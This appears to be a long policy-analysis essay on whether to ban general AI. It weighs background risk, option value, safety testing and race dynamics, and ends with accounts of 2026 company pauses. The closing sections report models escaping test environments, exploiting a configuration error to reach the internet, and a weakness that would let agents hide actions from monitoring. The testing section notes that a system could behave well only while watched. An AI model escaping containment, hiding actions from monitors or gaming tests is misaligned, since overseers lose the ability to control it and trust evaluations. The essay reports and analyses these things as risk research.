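| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
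| All other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |

Ord puts the total risk, including AI, at about 1 in 6. Taking away his 1 in 10 for AI leaves roughly 7 percent for the century, or 0.07 percent a year. (The separate rows come to nearly 9 percent, because Ord rounds his figures.)

About 96 percent of the sum comes from the top three rows, where the evidence is weakest. "Other human-made dangers" is a mixed group that includes lasting dystopia, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments and aliens, according to MichaelA in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA finds even that surprisingly precise. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that Thorstad thinks Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is too high, and that two other researchers call extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely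 unlikely. In a 2008 survey, however, experts on global catastrophes gave a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, close to Ord's total.

### Disasters that people would survive

Most of the disasters people worry about would leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other modellers expect much less smoke, and even under the higher estimate, about three billion people would survive. Epidemics after the European conquest killed around 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas without causing extinction.

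Forecasts of ordinary epidemics are little help in estimating the risk to humanity's survival, because only a tiny fraction of epidemics could threaten the species. LongtermWiki's account of bioweapons reports that experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent because of AI. Over ten years, that is a 3 percent chance, or 14 percent with the increase from AI.

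On the impersonal view, a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills five billion people, because survivors can rebuild. For people alive today the difference is smaller, since either war would kill most of them. Yet background risk barely changes the calculation in years of life, because ordinary deaths are so much more common. Using the actual number of deaths, adding a 0.07 percent yearly risk of extinction raises the break-even risk for a ten-year ban from 7.1 to about 7.7 percent.

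A disaster that people survive can still make the later launch of general AI more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that a war between great powers would make countries compete harder and cooperate less on AI. If there were a 10 percent chance of such a war during the ban, and the war would raise the eventual risk from AI by ten percentage points, this would add one point to the total risk, more than the 0.7 points from direct extinction at Ord's rate.

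### How much safer the delay has to make AI

At 0.07 percent a year, a ten-year ban adds about 0.7 points of background risk. On the impersonal view, the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than roughly that amount. The exact figure is slightly lower, because surviving the next ten years matters only if the launch would have gone well. If B is the background risk during the delay and p the risk of launching AI now, then

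break-even cut in AI risk = B × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − B)

With p at 10 percent, the cut has to be 0.63 points. The table compares three levels of background risk. The last two columns show the results if safety research lowers the risk from AI by 5 percent of its current level each year, the slower of the two rates Bostrom uses for the years before general AI exists.

| Background risk per year | Added in ten years | Cut needed if AI risk is 10% | Lowest AI risk at which a ten-year ban helps | Best delay if AI risk is 10% |
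| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1 points | 0.09 points | 0.25% | 77 years |
| 0.07% | 0.7 points | 0.63 points | 1.7% | 39 years |
| 0.5% | 4.9 points | 4.6 points | 11.4% | 2 years |

Ten years of research at that rate would lower a 10 percent risk by 4 percentage points. That is six times the cut needed to offset the risk of other catastrophes if that risk is 0.07 percent a year, but not enough if it is 0.5 percent. Even then, a delay of about two years would help, because the early years of research remove the most risk.

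The 0.5 percent figure is hard to defend, though. It implies a 39 percent chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future within a century. Even if AI accounted for none of the 19 percent in the 2008 survey, that estimate would amount to only about 0.23 percent a year. Background risk is therefore a weak objection to a ten-year ban for someone who accepts the survey median of 10 percent for AI and cares mainly about humanity's survival. It is a much stronger objection for someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent, because safety research would then reduce that risk by only 0.4 percentage points in ten years, and at Ord's rate the ban would make a catastrophe more likely.

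These calculations all assume that safe general AI would immediately end the background risk. If it only halved that risk, the ban would add half as much danger, and the break-even cut would be about half as large.

### McAleese's comparison

McAleese asks when delay raises total risk, and separates Ord's dangers by type. Nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters accumulate, and together they add only about 0.003 percent a year. For AI, he guesses that a launch in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk, and that safety research could bring it close to zero in about 50 years, or one percentage point a year. The gain from a year's delay is then some 300 times the accumulating risk. If there were no other dangers, he writes, humanity could wait a thousand years without a significant build-up. (It would come to about 3 percent, which many people would call significant.)

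The risk from new technologies such as synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology comes much closer to the risk from AI. McAleese treats Ord's three largest non-AI risks as one-time risks and puts their total at about 8 percent for the century, similar to Ord's 10 percent for AI. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to other risks, and tends to raise it if the other risks are larger or growing.

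That rule is only a rough guide, because the size of each danger matters less than how quickly delay changes it. A risk of 8 percent a century, spread evenly, is 0.08 percentage points a year, far below the one point a year by which he expects safety research to reduce the risk from AI. By his numbers, waiting would be right even if the other technologies were several times as dangerous as AI. But if research could lower the risk from AI by only 0.05 points a year, waiting would be wrong even if AI were the largest danger.

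McAleese says his estimates are very uncertain but need only be right to within a factor of ten. This is true when he compares AI with nuclear war or asteroids, but not when he compares it with new technologies, because if research were ten times slower than he guesses, a year's delay would gain 0.1 points and lose about 0.08.

He prefers to slow every dangerous technology and speed up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. He doesn't recommend rushing to build AI before the other dangerous technologies arrive, since that would leave less time to make it safe. A narrow-only policy carries out only part of that approach, because it slows general AI but not the riskiest parts of biology.

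### Whether general AI would protect people

Bostrom expects aligned superintelligence to help countries avoid war, advise leaders on the consequences of large decisions and counter new bioweapons. A 2026 essay in Persuasion, written in reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence, makes a similar argument. It argues that claims about AI become more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". For example, an AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all viruses. The essay also lists asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies among the threats that advanced AI could reduce.

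The essay is right that a ban on general AI can give up protection as well as remove danger. But a list of possible uses doesn't show how much risk general AI would remove, and several of the examples don't need general AI. Astronomers have already traced the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. A program that only designs vaccines would be legal under a narrow-only policy. The essay also argues that AI can't keep improving itself indefinitely. If that limit keeps AI well short of superintelligence, a ban would also give up less protection.

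Narrow tools could do a good deal against pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "stealth" scenario, in which a pathogen with no early symptoms infects most of humanity before anyone notices. A narrow program that searched genetic data from sewage for unfamiliar sequences could give an early warning. In their "wildfire" scenario, disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing fail. Protective equipment and people willing to keep working would be in short supply, and more intelligence would help mainly if someone had used it beforehand. Suppose general AI would remove 80 percent of background risk and narrow tools remove 30 percent. The ban would then leave background risk 0.35 points higher than general AI would, which is half of the original 0.7 points.

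People can avoid some dangers by not creating them. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Halting that work requires agreement among scientists and funders and does not depend on more capable AI.

General AI could also raise the background risk. Bostrom himself thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time general AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. He mentions new bioweapons, swarms of armed drones, political breakdown and a contest between states that leads to a major war. A ban on general AI would leave some of these dangers in place, because narrow systems can also design pathogens and fly drones. AI advice on avoiding war helps only if leaders follow it. Ord's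 figures don't show whether general AI would raise or lower the risk overall, and his "other" row includes dystopia, which powerful AI could make easier to impose.

### Whether the danger grows while people wait

Bostrom expects background risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear. The clearest reason is that making a dangerous pathogen keeps getting cheaper and requiring less skill, so small groups may one day be able to do what only states could before. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also point to rising tension between nuclear powers and the loss of arms-control treaties. One encouraging trend is that the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 today.

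If the yearly risk started at 0.07 percent and doubled over the ten years, the ban would add about 1 percentage point of background risk, instead of the 0.7 points it would add if the yearly risk stayed constant. If the yearly risk rose tenfold, the ban would add about 2.7 points. Safety research that lowered a 10 percent AI risk by 4 points would still outweigh the added risk in both cases.

Even without superintelligence, economic growth might shorten the dangerous period. Bostrom summarises an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity is now advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection against them. On this argument, faster growth would raise the danger for a while but bring safety sooner. In the earlier growth example, a ten-year ban leaves the economy about four years behind, so it would prolong the dangerous period by about four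 years and add roughly 0.3 percentage points of risk at Ord's rate. The argument assumes that richer societies buy more safety, and that growth doesn't create new dangers faster than they can pay to control them.

A permanent ban fares much worse because exposure to these other risks never ends. At a constant 0.07 percent a year, the accumulated background risk passes 10 percent after about 150 years, while at 0.5 percent a year it takes 21 years. People who want to ban general AI permanently therefore need another way to make the world safer, such as far better defences against disease or a lasting end to the threat of nuclear war.

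## Deciding when the estimates are uncertain

Two people who both put the risk from general AI at 10 percent may have very different reasons. Suppose one is an engineer who has studied such systems for years and believes that one launch in ten would go wrong for reasons nobody could find in advance. The other has barely looked into the subject. She expects a year of good research to change her estimate, with a four in five chance of lowering it to 2 percent and a one in five chance of raising it to 42 percent. Her expected estimate is still 10 percent, so a calculation that uses only the average treats the two people alike, even though she has a good reason to wait for the research and he doesn't.

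### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop now or later but could not restore once they had built on it. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone now has an extra value, called option value, because they can still act on what they learn. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are indifferent to risk.

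Suppose general AI is worth +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and that never launching it is worth 0. Waiting costs a tenth of the gain, so safe AI is worth only 90 after the wait. If p is the probability that the AI is unsafe, launching now is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, or 45 at a risk of 5 percent. The value of waiting depends on what people find out:

| What waiting reveals | Value of waiting at 5% risk | Risk above which waiting beats launching |
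| --- | --- | --- |
| For certain whether the AI is safe | 85.5 | 1.0% |
| The same, but one safe system in ten fails by mistake | 77 | 1.9% |
| Only half of the unsafe cases | 60.5 | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 35.5 | Never |

When waiting reveals nothing and doesn't make the AI safer, people face the same choice later and have lost a tenth of the gain. In the other cases without false alarms, waiting is better if

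p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of waiting ÷ (share of unsafe cases caught × loss)

At an estimate of 10 percent, launching now is worth −10, so the engineer should never launch and gains nothing by waiting. The woman who expects to learn something should wait, then launch only if her estimate falls to 2 percent. Her plan is worth about 55.

The low thresholds in the table depend on a catastrophe being ten times as bad as success is good. If the two were equal in size, waiting for a certain answer would make sense only above a risk of 9 percent. In Bostrom's simplest model, success gives the average living person 1,360 extra years and failure takes away 40, which puts the threshold at about 77 percent. People who learn that the AI is deadly avoid an early death, but they still have only an ordinary life ahead. On his assumptions, living people gain far more from research that makes the AI safe than from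 research that shows it is unsafe.

Option value alone also doesn't determine whether to wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it is never negative when information arrives with time, but can be too small to justify waiting. In the example, at a risk of 0.5 percent, a certain answer is worth 5 and waiting costs almost 10. They add that option value isn't a separate benefit to add to the others, because a calculation that allows for later decisions already includes it.

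Uncertainty may also be a weaker reason for caution in practice than in theory. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more. The rule that irreversibility favours caution also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails if people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary from year to year. A yes-or-no decision about launching general AI, though, is close to the simple case in which the rule works best.

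### What people could learn under a ban

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't, which matters a great deal for a narrow-only policy. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill a well off the Californian coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If people can learn only by developing something, the case for developing a little of it becomes stronger.

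Waiting would reduce some of the uncertainty about general AI, as it would in the forest example. Ten years with only narrow AI would show how much narrow tools can do for medicine and growth, and how well governments can monitor chips and data centres. The shares of benefits retained under narrow AI, which are invented in this comparison, could then be replaced with measured ones.

The question of whether a system more capable than its makers would stay under their control is more like the oil case, because weaker systems may differ from it in the way that matters for control. People learned what they did from the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI was running general agents. A strict narrow-only policy would prevent such incidents, but it would also prevent people from learning from them.

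The decision then depends partly on how much development is needed to reduce the uncertainty. An oil company doesn't need to drill a hundred wells if one can show whether the oil is there. Likewise, a government could forbid general AI in the economy but let a few closely guarded laboratories build small general systems for research. The comparison fails if the experiment itself can cause the catastrophe. A dry well costs the company some money, but an escaped system might leave nobody able to use the result. The laboratory exception is therefore a good idea only for systems too weak to do irreparable harm, and researchers may learn the least from those.

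### Tests instead of a date

A model by Bostrom separates learning about an AI system from making it safer. The model assumes that once general AI exists, its risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Nobody knows which, and all seven values are equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk at that moment, so a system with a 30 percent risk fails 30 percent of the time.

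By the first test, safety work has lowered the average to 40 percent. Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence) lowers the estimate to 24 percent if the system passes and raises it to 64 percent if it fails. If the system passes a second test after more safety work, the estimate falls to 13 percent, compared with 32 percent if researchers had done the same work without testing. At the speeds Bostrom assumes for the period after general AI arrives, the tests come about two months and seven months into that period.

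The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and hold back if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed launch date. Bostrom finds that when the initial risk isn't high, this plan typically leads to a launch within a year or two. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

A narrow-only policy would postpone all of this, because the tests can't begin until there is a general system to examine. If research during a ten-year ban lowered the risk by 5 percent a year, the average would fall from 50 to 30 percent, but people would know no more about which of the seven cases they were in. Passing two tests would achieve more in seven months than that decade of research, and a system has about an even chance of passing both.

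The model assumes crude tests, which understates how useful testing could be. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so one result barely distinguishes them. But the model also assumes that the most dangerous systems are the most likely to fail, which overstates the value of testing. A system that recognised the test and behaved well until its release would pass every time. In the example with +100 and −1,000, such systems are the unsafe cases that waiting doesn't catch, and if they were the only unsafe cases, testing would be worthless.

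### Adopting the technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) examine a choice between banning a new technology and using it everywhere. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors can go back to the old technology, while others cannot and must bear the damage.

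In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of that chance, which falls to about 13 percent after ten years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

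The economy should then adopt the new technology slowly, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. According to their formula, no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years at the lower rate or the first nine at the higher rate. Part of this wait comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which leaves little to gain from adopting it early, so the result supports a ten-year ban less strongly than it seems to.

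Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when the benefits keep growing for a long time, a short delay loses only a small part of them. The result holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's output. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

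The model applies less well to the dangers that a narrow-only policy is mainly meant to prevent. A disaster in the model harms only the sectors that use the technology, so a cautious start limits the damage. By contrast, the harm from an AI system that escaped from a bank's computers wouldn't be confined to banking. The model also requires the technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 percent a year in the example. This rules out the growth of 10 percent or more that makes general AI attractive in other models.

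The conclusion also depends on people being able to learn about the harms without using the technology. Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite result by assuming that regulators discover the harms of AI from its use in the real world. Faster adoption then reveals the harms sooner, and this argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology afterwards. Both results can be right about different dangers. Schools can try a chatbot, find that pupils learn less and withdraw it, although Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that withdrawal would be so easy. Learning from use doesn't work for extinction, because it can't be reversed.

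Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because each bears only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors adopt it freely and keep it out of the most vulnerable sectors until people know more. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone. Such a rule resembles a narrow-only policy but sorts AI by where people use it instead of by how general it is. It could allow a general assistant in a travel agency but delay a narrow program that runs part of the power grid.

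### Bans that never end

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, favours waiting because people can't undo the launch of general AI. But a ban may be hard to undo too. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where countries can't recover the money they spend on acting early or reverse the warming that occurs if they wait. People who die during a ban on general AI can't benefit from anything learned in the meantime, and everyone loses if the ban is never lifted.

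Suppose that, in the example, waiting reveals for certain whether the AI is safe, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the ban becomes permanent even if it is. The risk above which waiting is better than launching then rises from 1.0 to 1.9 percent. If the chance of a permanent ban is one in two, the threshold is 5.2 percent. These changes are small because a catastrophe is so much worse than a lost opportunity in this example. If a catastrophe were only as bad as success is good, the one-in-ten chance would raise the threshold from 9 to 16 percent.

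The repeated postponement that Bostrom warns about could happen in two ways. Officials who have decided to launch might irrationally keep putting it off, because whenever the date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefit still seems distant. Postponement could also continue if officials act rationally, because those who are healthy and middle-aged can wait a few decades, and by then officials in the same position will have replaced them.

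Competition normally prevents this kind of delay, so the danger depends on who imposes the ban. A leading company that pauses alone can hold out only until a rival catches up. A government can hold out much longer, especially if it came to power through widespread hostility to AI that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could develop the technology elsewhere and show that it was safe. He also worries that the authorities enforcing it could become totalitarian, which might be as hard to reverse as the ban.

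An expiry date is the simplest protection. The ban would end after ten years unless legislators voted to renew it, so doing nothing would no longer keep it in place. But legislators can also renew a law out of habit. If they vote every year, with a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, the ban has about a one in three chance of lasting another ten years. And if they let it lapse while the evidence is still bad, the danger returns.

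If a ban ends when stated conditions are met, its end depends on what people have learned. Bostrom thinks allowing general AI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a plain ban, but that the standards could be hard to write precisely enough. Requiring broad scientific agreement, for example, would let a few determined sceptics keep the ban in place. A numerical condition is clearer. If a system passes 300 independent tests in a row, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. That holds only for situations like those in the tests, and only if the system doesn't behave differently when someone is watching.

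The best arrangement probably combines the two. Legislators could publish the conditions at the start, have an independent body report on them every year, and require a new vote to continue the ban after a fixed date. Old and seriously ill people should have a say, since they lose the most from another year's delay.

Vague rules can also do damage while the ban is in force. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. Companies might likewise invest less in medical AI if they couldn't tell whether regulators would later classify it as general, and the retained share would then fall.

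### Extreme losses on both sides

The precautionary principle is a more general argument for a ban. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes it as a call to slow down and learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. According to the article, the signatories of a March 2023 open letter were following this principle when they asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Acemoglu, but the laboratories didn't stop.

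In his work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason for taking extreme losses seriously. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a loss of 10, a one in a hundred chance of a loss of 100, a one in a thousand chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would never exceed about 1.1. So the expected loss depends almost entirely on how quickly the probabilities shrink, and people have the least evidence about the rarest losses. Weitzman concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give a false sense of precision when the worst outcomes are poorly understood.

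His argument is a good reason not to ignore a 1 percent risk of extinction just because 99 percent of outcomes are fine. But it makes the expected loss infinite only if extinction is infinitely bad. In the calculations for living people, the loss is finite because nobody can lose more than the years they have left. The impersonal view also counts future people, which makes the loss vastly larger but still finite if the number of those people is finite.

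A deeper problem with using either argument to support a ban is that a world without general AI also faces extreme losses, from engineered pandemics, nuclear war or a ban that never ends. If both paths could lead to an infinite loss, the calculation can't show which is better. A rule that judges each choice by its worst possible outcome can't either, since humanity could die out with or without a ban.

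People therefore have to go back to comparing probabilities. Suppose a ten-year ban lowers the risk from AI from 10 to 6 percent, adds 0.7 points of background risk, and has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. Someone who considers a permanent ban as bad as extinction should oppose it, because on that view it raises the total risk by about 1.7 points. Someone who considers a permanent ban a tenth as bad should support it, because the total then falls by about 2.8 points. They can't settle this by appealing to precaution, because they disagree about whether losing general AI forever is itself a catastrophe.

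Precaution has some force when a ban is genuinely temporary, but it is then the same as the argument from option value, which is only as strong as the prospect of learning something during the ban and then ending it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Given this uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay instead recommends resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Examples include hospitals that can work without their computers, better detection of new diseases and quicker repair of faulty software. These would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an extraordinary danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in its own right.

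If AI is a normal technology, a ban does harm and prevents nothing. In the example with +100 and −1,000, an unnecessary ban loses only 10, the loss from waiting. If economic and political damage raised that loss to 50, the risk above which a ban is worthwhile would rise from 1 to almost 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a ban to do great harm but give no figure for it, so their argument implies a higher threshold without showing how much higher.

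Resilience includes defences that prevent a disaster as well as the ability to recover from one, so it matters even for extinction, from which nobody can recover. Good air filters and stocks of protective equipment might prevent an engineered disease from spreading, and an AI system that used one to attack people would face the same obstacles as a terrorist. But people can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, and a system much more capable than they are might find a method of attack that nobody had defended against.

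How far resilience can replace a ban therefore depends on the kind of danger. In the earlier breakdown of a 10 percent default risk, deliberate misuse accounted for three points and loss of control for five. If better defences halved the risk from misuse and did nothing about the rest, the total would fall to 8.5 percent. The ban in that example would cut it to 3 percent, before counting any danger the ban itself created. Governments could also do both, in which case the defences would halve the 1.5 points of misuse risk that remained under the ban and bring the total down to 2.25 percent.

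## When rival states or firms do not join

The value of a ban on general AI depends much more on what others do than the value of stocking air filters or preparing hospitals, which a country can do alone. A country or company that stops building general AI on its own gives up its own systems for certain, but the world becomes safer only if nobody else builds general AI instead.

### A test for stopping alone

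Suppose a country's own general AI would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival's would carry 20 percent because the rival takes fewer precautions. If the country goes ahead, it gets there first and the total risk is 10 percent. If it stops, the total risk is 20 percent multiplied by the chance that the rival builds general AI anyway. Stopping therefore lowers the risk only if that chance is below one half. In general, stopping lowers the risk if

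rival's chance of building < own risk ÷ rival's risk

The result depends on what kind of rival the country faces. The figures here are invented, and the comparison is always with the 10 percent risk of going ahead:

| Rival | Chance it builds if the country stops | Risk of its system | Total risk | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless, carries on regardless | 90% | 20% | 18% | +8 |
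| Equally careful, carries on regardless | 90% | 10% | 9% | −1 |
| Slows down and takes more care | 60% | 12% | 7.2% | −2.8 |
| Careless, but relies on copying | 30% | 20% | 6% | −4 |

If the two systems are equally risky, stopping can't make things worse, but it achieves little when the rival is almost certain to continue.

Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players considered their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A leader who pauses sets an example and lets the other side catch up, so both results give some reason to expect the rival to act more safely. But people in a game have far less at stake than governments do.

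Stopping works best against a rival that advances by copying the leader, because once the leader stops, the rival runs out of things to copy. The leader can also make copying harder without stopping. Anthropic, for example, now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to protect them from theft, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The test assumes that the first general system protects against later ones, so that a rival's later system adds no danger. If it doesn't, a country that goes ahead faces the risk from its own system as well as the rival's. With a careless rival that has a 90 percent chance of building a system whatever the country does, the total risk is about 26 percent if the country goes ahead and 18 percent if it stops. So people who expect the first superintelligence to protect the world from later ones have a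 reason to race, while those who expect several systems to coexist have a reason to stop.

The world may also lose less than it would under a global ban. If the rival launches one year later and shares the resulting treatments, people alive today lose one year of medical progress instead of ten. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life and the actual number of deaths, a fall in risk from 10 to about 9.4 percent would make up for that lost year. If the rival kept the treatments for itself, the loss would be larger.

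### How a race makes everyone less careful

The test treats each side's risk as fixed, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

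A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. Skill varies evenly between 0 and μ (mu), and there are n equal teams. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and it now wins those races with a more dangerous system. The gain and the loss balance when

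s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. If skill matters more than cutting corners (a high μ), teams are more careful. The model's formulas for what teams know about each other give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
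| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information can't adjust their risk-taking to their position in the race.

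These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that teams can't stop, negotiate or share their work, and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, precautions may save time for a company whose systems keep escaping.

A later model also differs on the effect of rivals knowing each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that a low risk can keep firms racing forever, that a high risk rules racing out, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Both models can be right. Rivals in an all-out race use information about each other to judge how many corners they have to cut, but once they have agreed to slow down, they need it to check that nobody is cheating.

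### A leader can wait only as long as its lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. Halving enmity raises that level to 0.6 for the same lead.

A company that is three months ahead, which fits Bostrom's estimate of current leads, can spend three months on safety before a rival catches up. If safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, those three months reduce a 10 percent risk to 9.7 percent. At the rate of 70 percent a year that Bostrom assumes for the first months after general AI exists, they reduce it to 7.4 percent, so a lead, like a pause, is more useful in that period.

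The companies themselves have trouble measuring the gap. OpenAI has proposed publishing how accurately its models predict the next piece of text, as a rough equivalent of IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that comparisons are difficult because laboratories calculate this accuracy differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of the article. A company that can't tell how far ahead it is will probably stop too early or too late.

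The best private models also have a lead over models that anyone can download. If that lead is six months, a pause that only private laboratories observe keeps a given capability out of public hands for about six months, however long the pause lasts. A longer delay would require the developers of downloadable models either to join the pause or to lose access to the chips they need.

The gap between countries may be larger in chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying so because his government's export policy depends on it. A lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in AI, since better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

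### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development, even alone, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment when it replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Its main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the total risk depends on every leading developer, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and less responsible ones could take the lead. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

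The first row of the table shows this case, where the rival is both careless and nearly certain to continue. If those two beliefs about the rival are right, the argument is sound. But every company can believe the same about the others. Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 10 percent and the other's at 20, and each is sure the other will continue, so neither stops. If both systems actually carry a 15 percent risk, either company could stop without raising the total risk, and the two could eliminate it by stopping together. Companies are poor judges of whether they are the careful one, and believing that they are gives them a reason to keep selling their product.

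Companies have nevertheless paused several times since then. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved a planned release this year.

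The September pause did improve safety somewhat. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

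Anthropic's delay is longer. It has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and may extend the wait if its safeguards aren't ready. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security. But smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time.

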